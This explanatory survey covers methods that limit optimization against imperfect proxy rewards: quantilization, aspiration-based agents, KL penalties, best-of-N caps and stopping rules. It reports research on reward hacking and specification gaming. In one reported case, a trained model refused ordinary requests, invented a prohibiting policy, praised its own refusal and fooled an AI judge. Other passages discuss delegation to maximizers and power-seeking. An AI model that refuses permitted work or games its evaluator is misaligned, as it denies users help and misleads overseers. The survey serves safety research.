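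The opposite error, missing a harmful input, is more dangerous, since such an input can look ordinary. A CoinRun test level has the same walls, monsters and coins as a training level, and only the coin's position has changed. A detector that compares overall appearance might not flag it. In a sharper example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training it accompanied an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the team substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and repeatedly lost points. The scene still showed a bot moving between spheres, as in training, and the one clear sign of trouble was the falling score, which the agent could observe but did not act on.

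The mathematical guarantee that Yu and colleagues give for their method has the same gap. It holds in a simplified setting where the reward model is wrong only about features that don't matter for the true reward and that the detector can recognise as unfamiliar. If the reward model is wrong about familiar answers, a novelty penalty won't lower their scores and may even favour them. For example, a confident, well-formatted answer with a mistake in the second line would look very familiar. Someone who wants to get a bad answer past such a detector can therefore try to make it look normal.

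## Quantilization: choosing at random among good options

A system that uses quantilization picks at random from the better options that a trusted source might have chosen, instead of taking the option with the highest proxy score. This limits the damage from extreme options even if nobody can tell which ones are harmful, whereas a novelty detector protects a system only from errors that look unfamiliar. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method in 2015. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a program whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. If it maximizes expected profit, it may crash the market, because its goal includes no penalty for a crash.

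### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a proxy score for each option, a base distribution and a number *q* between 0 and 1. The base distribution gives each option's probability under some ordinary, trusted way of acting, for example how often a human trader would choose it. The quantilizer then chooses an option as follows.

1. Rank the options from the highest proxy score to the lowest.
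2. Starting at the top, add up their base probabilities until the total reaches *q*. If an option would take the total past *q*, keep only the part that fits.
3. Discard everything else and divide the remaining probabilities by *q*, so that they add up to 1.
4. Pick an option at random with these new probabilities.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore chooses at random from the best tenth of what the trusted source would do. When *q* is 1, a quantilizer imitates the source. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it turns into a maximizer that can use only the options in the base distribution.

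Suppose a trading program has four possible plans. The most profitable one, crashing the market, does 100 units of damage that the proxy leaves out. The other three do no damage.

| Plan | Base probability | Expected profit (proxy) | Probability when *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash the market | 0.001 | 50 | 0.01 |
| Make an exceptional trade | 0.049 | 12 | 0.49 |
| Make a good trade | 0.15 | 8 | 0.50 |
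| Buy a safe fund | 0.8 | 5 | 0 |

The top two plans account for 0.05 of the base probability, and the third supplies the other 0.05. The expected hidden cost is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 for the human trader and 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the quantilizer. It is 100 for a maximizer, which crashes the market every time.

### Why the hidden cost stays limited

Write *γ*(*a*) for the base probability of option *a* and *Q*(*a*) for the quantilizer's. Options that the quantilizer keeps in full have probability *γ*(*a*)/*q*, the one at the cut-off has at most that, and the discarded ones have zero. So for every option,

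*Q*(*a*) ≤ *γ*(*a*) / *q*

Now let *C*(*a*) be the hidden cost of option *a*, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *C*(*a*) and adding up over all the options gives

Σ *Q*(*a*) *C*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *γ*(*a*) *C*(*a*)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the right side is the trusted source's expected hidden cost divided by *q*. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most ten times the trusted source's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most a hundred times. The trading example reaches this limit because all the hidden cost comes from the top-ranked plan. If the cost were spread evenly over the plans, quantilizing would not increase the expected cost.

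Taylor also proved that no other method gets a better proxy score at the same level of risk. If a chooser may not make any option more than 1/*q* times likelier, it does best by raising the top option to that limit, then the next one, and so on until the probability runs out, as a quantilizer does. A method that exceeds the limit for some option has a weaker guarantee, because all of the hidden harm might lie in that option. *When to use quantilization*, an essay by the researcher Ryan Carey, points out that this counts against the common compromise of scoring each option on a mixture of proxy value and familiarity and taking the best one. That method still puts all its probability on a single option, which could be the disastrous one.

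### How small *q* should be

In the trading example, we can measure profit and damage in the same units and see how the result changes with *q*.

| *q* | Expected profit | Expected hidden cost | Profit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5.84 | 0.1 | 5.74 |
| 0.1 | 10.38 | 1 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 12.76 | 2 | 10.76 |
| 0.01 | 15.80 | 10 | 5.80 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 100 | −50 |

The best value is 0.05, and at 0.01 almost all of the benefit over imitation is gone. But a real designer couldn't draw up this table, because the harm is hidden. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing multi-step reward hacking, identifies this as the method's shortcoming, since it is hard to assess what counts as good enough.

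The right value of *q* also depends on how large the proxy's errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines a proxy whose correlation with the goal is 0.9. If its errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but not exponentially rare, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive, so a *q* of 0.1 may be much too strict.

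*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) simulates a system that discards candidates that fail an imperfect safety check, then uses best-of-*N* selection on the rest. A rare class of unsafe candidates passes the check, and the reward model sometimes greatly overrates them. The system's choice is unsafe 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192 candidates. A 0.1-quantilizer working from the same accepted candidates would make an unsafe choice at most 23% of the time. With a *q* of 0.02, the bound would exceed 100% and give no protection.

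### When imitation or maximizing is safer

The proof above assumes that the proxy leaves out only harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked what happens when it can also leave out benefits. True performance is then the proxy score plus a hidden part, which may be positive or negative. The analysis assumes only that the hidden part, averaged over the trusted source's behaviour, is no worse than −*k*, because a teacher may forget to mention a danger but will usually avoid it when demonstrating the task. Carey then compared the worst results that each strategy could produce.

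If the hidden part is never positive, quantilizing gives the best guarantee, which is the quantilizer's average proxy score minus *k*/*q*. Carey extended Taylor's result to allow hidden benefits up to a limit *c*, but this lowers the guarantee by *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*, which is 9 units when *q* is 0.1 and *c* is 1. The guarantee falls because hidden benefits in the discarded options may have been making up for hidden costs in the options the quantilizer keeps.

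If hidden losses can't exceed *c* but hidden benefits have no limit, quantilizing is never the best choice. A maximizer is guaranteed at least the top proxy score minus *c*, and an imitator is guaranteed at least the source's average proxy score minus *k*. The larger of these is the best available guarantee. If the worst possible hidden loss in the trading example were 3, the maximizer would be guaranteed at least 47 and the imitator at least 5.74.

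If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitating the source has any guarantee. Suppose the top-scoring option has a base probability of 0.1 and a hidden loss of 1,000, and the lowest-scoring option has the same probability and a hidden gain of 1,000. The source breaks even on average, but a 0.1-quantilizer always chooses the top option and loses 1,000. Increasing the hidden gain and loss equally would make the quantilizer's loss as large as we like.

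In an essay, Carey considers which of these assumptions is realistic and rejects a limit on losses, since an AI system's actions could do enormous harm. Carey also suggests that both gains and losses are effectively unlimited for a fully general, autonomous task, which would leave imitation as the only safe choice. Quantilizing might still suit narrower tasks if it is enough to do somewhat better than a person, the designers have expressed everything important in either the proxy or the demonstrations, and the system doesn't make large, unnoticed benefits any rarer. Carey leaves open whether useful tasks that meet these conditions exist.

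### Three games with misleading scores

Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games, each with a proxy that differed from the true score. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a finish line, and the true score falls by one point at every time step. The proxy was the car's distance to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot has to keep moving forward without falling, but the proxy was how far it leaned forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the ordinary game score, and the true score subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

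The base distributions came from recordings of people playing 901 games of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by proxy score, kept the top fraction *q* and trained a network to imitate those. Carey compared it with a network that imitated all the recordings and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

The maximizers got high proxy scores and low true scores in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in every game, but they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, with a *q* of 0.01. Larger values of *q* barely helped there, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in both Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization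 outperforms the baselines overstates these results.

Video Pinball is the most surprising case, because it is the only one of the three games where the theory gives a guarantee, since its hidden part is purely a penalty. But the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and Carey's networks only approximated one from a limited set of recordings. The top 1% of 380 games is about four games, compared with 38 for Hopper, so a shortage of examples may explain some of the difference. The guarantee also covers only the worst case, and does not imply that a quantilizer will beat imitation on average.

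### When the reward signal is wrong

Carey's proxies were wrong by design, whereas *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is false in certain states because of a faulty sensor, a programming error or the agent's own tampering. One example is a household robot that receives falsely high rewards in the shower.

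They proved that no agent can avoid the problem without some assumption about the corruption. Even when they assumed that only a few states are corrupt and that good states are plentiful, a reward maximizer could still end up with nearly the worst possible result. An agent that treated the reward only as evidence of the true reward, which is the idea behind inverse reward design, could do just as badly. If the agent can learn about a state only by visiting it, it has no other evidence that a corrupt state's reward is false.

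Their quantilizing agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least *δ* and stays there. Suppose that *m* of the *N* states are corrupt and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Because good states are plentiful, at least (1 − *δ*)*N* states pass the threshold. At worst, *m* of those are corrupt and worth nothing, and the others are worth *δ*. The agent's average true reward is then at least

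*δ* × [1 − *m* / ((1 − *δ*)*N*)]

This is largest when *δ* = 1 − √(*m*/*N*), which gives (1 − √(*m*/*N*))². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent gets at least 0.94 of a possible 1.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and each empty tile was worth 0.1. They compared the quantilizing agents with a standard reward learner (Q-learning) and with a softmax version of it, which chose more randomly but favoured actions with higher estimated value. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs.

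| Agent | One goal tile | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, *δ* = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, *δ* = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, *δ* = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.765 |

The formula gives a threshold of 0.8, which did best with four goals but hardly helped with one, where the assumption that good states are plentiful fails. The quantilizers' results also varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations above 0.3 for four goals, because an agent that happens to settle on the corrupt tile stays there.

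The softmax agent's poor results show that randomness alone isn't enough. Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to a good state with almost the same observed reward. An agent that randomizes over actions will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while one that randomizes over states will end up there half the time. Everitt and colleagues therefore prefer to give the agent other sources of evidence where possible. If it can check a state's reward from a safe place, or from more than 2*m* different states, it can work out the true value by majority vote.

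### The base distribution has to be safe

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where "trusted" distributions are supposed to come from. The usual answer is human behaviour, with the norms that shape it. A uniform distribution over everything the system could do is much easier to specify, but it can give disasters a large share of the probability.

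*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters with an example in which a system controls two switches at a railway junction. People give a value of 0.9 to sending both trains straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning one of them, and 0 to turning both, which makes them crash. The proxy assigns the same values except that it gives the crash a 1, so a maximizer always crashes the trains. With a uniform base and a *q* of 0.5, a quantilizer chooses the crash half the time. Its average true value is 0.45, which is worse than the 0.5 from setting the switches at random. If the base instead comes from experienced signallers, who send both trains straight on 90% of the time and cause a crash once in a thousand, a 0.1-quantilizer crashes the trains 1% of the time. Its average true value is 0.89, slightly better than the signallers' own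 average of about 0.87.

Cross and colleagues also proved that when the possible states of the world form a continuous range, a proxy can match human values almost everywhere and still lead to the worst outcome when maximized. Their construction adds a thin spike of high proxy value at the worst state. They suggest quantilizers as one way forward, which is reasonable given the 1/*q* bound. If the proxy is badly wrong on a region with a base probability of 0.001, a 0.1-quantilizer ends up there at most 1% of the time. This only works if developers tested the proxy on the same distribution the quantilizer uses as its base.

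The bound helps little when the proxy's worst error involves a common output. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example with five possible outputs. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, mild selection raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, before stronger selection drives it down towards 0.10. When the proxy instead overrates an output with a base probability of 0.5, selection lowers the true reward from the start. A 0.5-quantilizer would choose that output every time. The harm would still be at most double that of the base distribution, but a base that makes this mistake half the time was already unsafe.

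Quantilizing is also riskier for ambitious tasks. If only one in a million human plans would cure a certain disease, *q* has to be about one in a million for the system to have a good chance of finding a cure. The hidden harm could then be up to a million times what it is for ordinary human plans. Quantilizing is therefore most useful when people already do the task fairly well and their better attempts would be good enough.

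### Many small choices

According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices. Suppose a harmful plan takes three unusual steps, each with a base probability of 0.1, and each step has the highest proxy score among the options available at that point. A human would take all three about once in a thousand attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses separately at each step would take all three every time.

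The standard reply is to quantilize once, over whole plans. The three-step plan then has a probability of at most 1%. However, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of situations they have to cover, so listing and ranking them all soon becomes impossible. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm that avoids this when the number of states is finite and the transition probabilities are known, though few real environments are understood that well. The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, much like that of ordinary optimization.

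Everitt and colleagues identified another way that choosing among whole plans can fail. If hundreds of high-scoring plans all get their reward from the same corrupt state, picking one at random achieves nothing. Their solution is to choose among plans that earn their rewards in different places, but they consider their own version too demanding to run in practice.

The same compounding can happen during development. Engineers might train a new model on a 0.1-quantilizer's choices, then use that model as the next base distribution. After three rounds of this, a harmful option could be up to a thousand times as likely as it was at the start.

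### Delegation and power

A system that only has to do well enough might build a maximizer, since a maximizer would certainly do well enough. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would rarely do this, because building a maximizer would be bizarre under the base distribution. This holds only if delegation is rare in that distribution. If 5% of the plans in it hand the task to an optimizing system, and those plans score highest, a 0.05-quantilizer will always delegate. The definition of a quantilizer doesn't require the new system to be a quantilizer too.

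A quantilizer might still seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that this tendency isn't limited to maximizers. Their example is a moment in the video game Pac-Man when the player can either die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. For every set of preferences that ranks death first, we can swap the values to get two others that rank survival first. Most goals therefore favour staying alive, because survival leads to more outcomes. The same counting argument applies to any decision method whose choices change in this way when its goal changes. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the analysis to quantilizers with a uniform base.

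A uniform base distribution favours gaining power, because more outcomes are available to an agent that has it, but a base drawn from human behaviour need not. If people would try to seize control of some resource once in a thousand attempts at a task, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most once in a hundred. That rate may be acceptable for minor rule-breaking, but hardly for a catastrophe if the system makes thousands of decisions a day.

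Other work supports limiting optimization without relying on quantilizers. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently capable maximizer causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. They also prove that the right amount of restraint can beat the safe starting behaviour even when the proxy carries very little information. Their method penalizes departures from that behaviour instead of using a cut-off. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and level of restraint exist, but doesn't provide a way to find them.

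### Aiming for a target

A different approach doesn't rank options by a proxy at all. SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that try to meet a target, which the team calls an aspiration. The simplest target is an average. Suppose an agent should collect six apples on average, and collecting more doesn't count as doing better. If one action brings four apples and another brings ten, the agent can take the first two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time.

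*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends this to several quantities at once. For example, a user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. Before each step, the agent works out which average totals it can still reach after each possible action. It then randomizes among actions so that the overall average stays within the target, and sets a new target for whichever situation comes next. Dima and colleagues prove that the average totals meet the request whenever it is feasible.

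An agent can usually satisfy such a request in many ways, so it can choose a cautious one. *Aspiration-based designs 1 informal introduction* suggests general criteria for caution, such as how much an action changes the environment or how novel the behaviour is. The agent then needs no trusted base distribution, but its safety depends on those criteria. If the only target were an average of six apples, the agent could choose a plan with a one-in-ten chance of sixty apples and otherwise none. The essay also acknowledges that an agent might get others to do the maximizing, but leaves that problem for later.

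The formal guarantee requires an accurate model of an environment that the agent can fully observe and in which no situation recurs. In *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, the team tried having agents learn from experience instead. The results were promising for simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, but the method fell short in more complex settings.

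## Penalties and stopping rules that limit optimization in trained models

Developers of language models usually limit optimization by controlling how far a model moves from its starting behaviour. They can penalize departures from that behaviour during training, cap how many candidate answers a reward model chooses from, or stop training early. Like quantilization, these limits work even if nobody knows which outputs the proxy overrates.

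### The KL penalty

The standard measure of how far a model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the starting model writes answer *x* with probability *Q*(*x*) and the trained model writes it with probability *P*(*x*), then

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln[*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Suppose a starting model gives formal answers half the time and chatty ones the other half, and training raises the share of formal answers to 90%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

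The textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual training objective. For prompts *x* and answers *y*, training looks for the model *π* that maximizes the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π*_ref)

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *π*_ref is the starting model and *β* is the penalty per nat of divergence from the starting model. In practice, the training program gives the reward once, at the end of the answer, but applies the penalty to each word or word fragment. Each penalty is *β* times the difference between the log probabilities that the model being trained and the starting model assign to that word or fragment.

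In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times *e*^(*r*/*β*). A two-point lead in score therefore multiplies an answer's probability relative to another's by about 7.4 if *β* is 1, and by about 55 if *β* is 0.5. A quantilizer never multiplies an option's probability by more than 1/*q*, but a KL penalty sets no such limit on any single answer.

Best-of-*N* selection has a divergence of ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 1.4 nats for 10 samples and only 5.9 for 1,000. A cap on *N* also gives a guarantee like the quantilizer's. An answer can be selected only if the model draws it, so *N* draws make it at most *N* times as likely as it was under the starting model. The expected hidden harm is therefore at most *N* times the starting model's.

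### The true score rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements. Collecting human judgments at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

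The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-*N*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods. Roughly, *a* is how fast the gold score improves at first and *b* is how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-*N*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.2, the best divergence would be 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. All of the gain would be gone at 25 nats, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion samples.

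Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*N* formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be accurate very close to the start of optimization, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller *b*. More training data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

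A KL divergence that is safe for one optimization method isn't necessarily safe for another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*N* for a similar amount of optimization, because some of the changes it makes to a model don't affect the reward. The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy scores.

The KL penalty didn't improve the best gold score available at any given divergence. Penalized runs stopped moving sooner, much as if training had been stopped early, and they had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

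"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in gold score mainly to extremal failure, in Garrabrant's sense, and describes its models as too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. This supports limiting optimization to prevent extremal failure, but it isn't evidence that such limits work against a model that deliberately exploits the proxy.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the proxies were smaller language models trained to copy its scores. When the proxies gave a score without reasoning first, every language model trained to maximize their scores ended up with high proxy scores and falling gold scores. Larger proxies delayed the fall, but adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

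When the proxies reasoned before scoring, the gold score kept rising, and rose much faster after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers of the model with the most striking results, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests, inventing a policy that prohibited them and then praising its own refusal. The model also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in a separate benchmark, and beat the baseline about 90% of the time in creative writing. A rule that stops training when the gold score falls would not have stopped this run.

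### Choosing when to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the true reward. They first checked how often stopping early could help, by optimizing proxies in thousands of small simulated worlds where they knew the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and in the rest, stopping early could only reduce it.

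Their explanation is geometric. We can describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state, and treat those frequencies as the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the agent's total reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises both. But the agent eventually reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it, which can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

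Let *θ* be the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and let *φ* be the angle between the agent's next move and the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward lies a further *θ* away on the other side, so the move is sure to help only if *φ* + *θ* is less than 90°. The proxy gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos *φ*, which gives the rule:

stop when proxy gain per unit of distance < sin *θ* × its largest possible value

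If *θ* is 30°, training should stop when moves become less than half as efficient as a move straight along the proxy's direction.

The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could start to fall, even if nearly all of the others would keep rising. It also needs a sound estimate of *θ*. If the real angle is larger than the estimate, the agent may do as badly as it would without a rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a limited number of expert judgments, but the behaviour frequencies are also hard to estimate in large environments.

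If some true scores are available, a developer can use them to find the peak directly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) do this for best-of-*N* and related methods in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

Their method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, where the true scores might come from an expensive judge. It calculates the expected true score for different values of *N* and finds the point where increasing *N* stops raising it. It can also tune *λ* in soft best-of-*N*, which picks one of the *N* answers at random with probability proportional to *e*^(*λ* × proxy score). The choice ignores the proxy when *λ* is 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-*N* as *λ* grows.

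In one test, the team made the proxy agree with the true score except among the top 5% of answers, where higher proxy scores went with lower true scores. With about 50 or more samples, the tuned soft version scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-*N*. In a second test, the team trained small reward models on comparisons with a quarter of the labels wrong, and tuning again found settings that avoided the decline. When a proxy was harmful from the start, the best *λ* was 0.

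The expected true score can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it has at most one whenever the true reward is bounded and never negative. Suppose answers are good if their proxy scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-3 then gives a good answer 61% of the time, best-of-50 only 5% and best-of-3,000 about 95%. The theorem does hold for best-of-*N* if true quality rises and then falls just once as the proxy score increases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* also reports simulations with a rise, a fall and a second rise for one type of error, but warns that the numerical results may be unreliable. Calculating the whole curve is therefore safer than relying on the first turning point.

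Another option is to keep selection from getting stricter as *N* grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes choosing at random among the answers that score above a threshold, which is essentially a quantilizer. Extra samples then make the choice more accurate without increasing the optimization pressure.

### When errors are heavy-tailed

Gao and colleagues measured what happened with particular reward models. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty can guarantee a good result in general. They treated the proxy as an answer's true value plus an error. The result depends on whether that error is heavy-tailed or light-tailed. An error is light-tailed if very large values are at least exponentially rare.

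For a heavy-tailed example, suppose the probability that the error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*², for *x* of at least 1. An error above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a million. Now let training raise that to one in a hundred and leave the relative probabilities of all the other answers unchanged. The divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

The answers with huge errors now contribute at least 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to the average proxy score. With this tail, errors above 1,000 average 2,000, so the average error rises from 2 to about 22. If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, moving their average by *m* would require at least *m*²/2 nats, so 0.08 nats could move it by 0.4 at most.

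With the heavy tail, the same gain can take even less divergence. If training makes errors above a million happen once in 100,000 answers, the average error again rises by about 20, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for every heavy-tailed distribution of rewards, a model can get as high an average score as we like with as little divergence as we like by going further out into the tail. If true value is light-tailed, a model that diverges so little from the starting model can't be much better than it, however high its score. A 0.1-quantilizer could have raised the one-in-a-million probability to at most one in 100,000.

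The theorem shows that such models exist, not that training will find them. Penalized training could also produce a model with a large divergence and a high true value.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the true value of the best penalized model grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker, provided that true value has no upper limit itself. Both conditions matter, as an example with light-tailed errors that depend on true value shows. Suppose true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the average, and adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. The error averages zero at every level of true value, but an answer with a proxy score of 10 is almost certainly a mediocre one with a large positive error, because a genuine 10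 is far rarer. As we demand higher proxy scores, the average true value of the selected answers levels off at 1. Kwa and colleagues, who devised the example, put this limit at 0, but selection favours the best of the mediocre answers.

They also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 random strings roughly followed a bell curve. So did the larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from a chatbot, but its scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then used an automated attack to search for text that the larger model would score highly. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chatbot was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

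These models' scores therefore seem to be light-tailed, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts and light-tailed scores don't strictly prove light-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall, which independent light-tailed errors wouldn't cause. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality, so that the answers a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason training on human feedback has worked.

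Heavy tails may be more common when a system changes the environment that the proxy measures. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* simulates a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to want whatever it shows them. The designers' proxy underestimates this effect but still has a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Of 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the one with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on the true goal, while the best available score was 56,539. The proxy's errors appeared to be heavy-tailed.

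A simple defence is to limit the size of rewards, so that no single answer can be worth thousands of ordinary ones. This works badly when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading program whose rewards can't go below −1 has no reason to prefer a moderate loss to a ruinous one. Another defence is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses Rényi divergences, a family of measures that can penalize very large increases in probability more heavily than KL does. It proves that a fixed limit on such a divergence also limits how far the proxy score can rise. The proof covers many heavy-tailed errors, but not those with tails as heavy as 1/*x*².

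### Penalizing the states an agent reaches

For a system that acts over many steps, the usual KL penalty compares its choice of action in each situation with a trusted policy's choice, but small differences can add up. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, simulated an insulin controller whose proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. The controller learned to make each dose slightly smaller than the trusted policy would, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

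They therefore compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. They call a reward function a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. For example, a traffic controller might use average speed as a proxy for short commutes, because the two are correlated when people drive normally. When the team maximized average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

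Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the trusted policy. This is stricter than requiring only that true reward fall from its peak. A system that gains ten points of true reward over the trusted policy and then loses three has passed its best stopping point, but it isn't reward hacking because it still does better than the trusted policy.

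Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward. If *r* is the correlation and we measure both gains in standard deviations under the trusted policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) *χ*²)]

Here *χ*² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (new frequency / old frequency) − 1 over the states and actions that the new policy visits. If the correlation is 0.9 and both the proxy gain and *χ*² are 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.63. With a correlation of 0.5, the guaranteed improvement falls to 0.27.

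Chi-squared divergence rises much faster than KL when a rare event becomes common. In the example with the 1/*x*² tail, raising a probability from one in a million to one in a hundred produces a KL divergence of 0.08 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100. An agent would need a very large gain in proxy reward to justify that change under the bound.

The team tested penalties in five environments. In the pandemic simulation, the agent set the level of lockdown and the proxy left out political costs. In the chatbot task, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one supplied the true reward. In the gridworld, a robot watered tomatoes but also got proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best strength for each penalty. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

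| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
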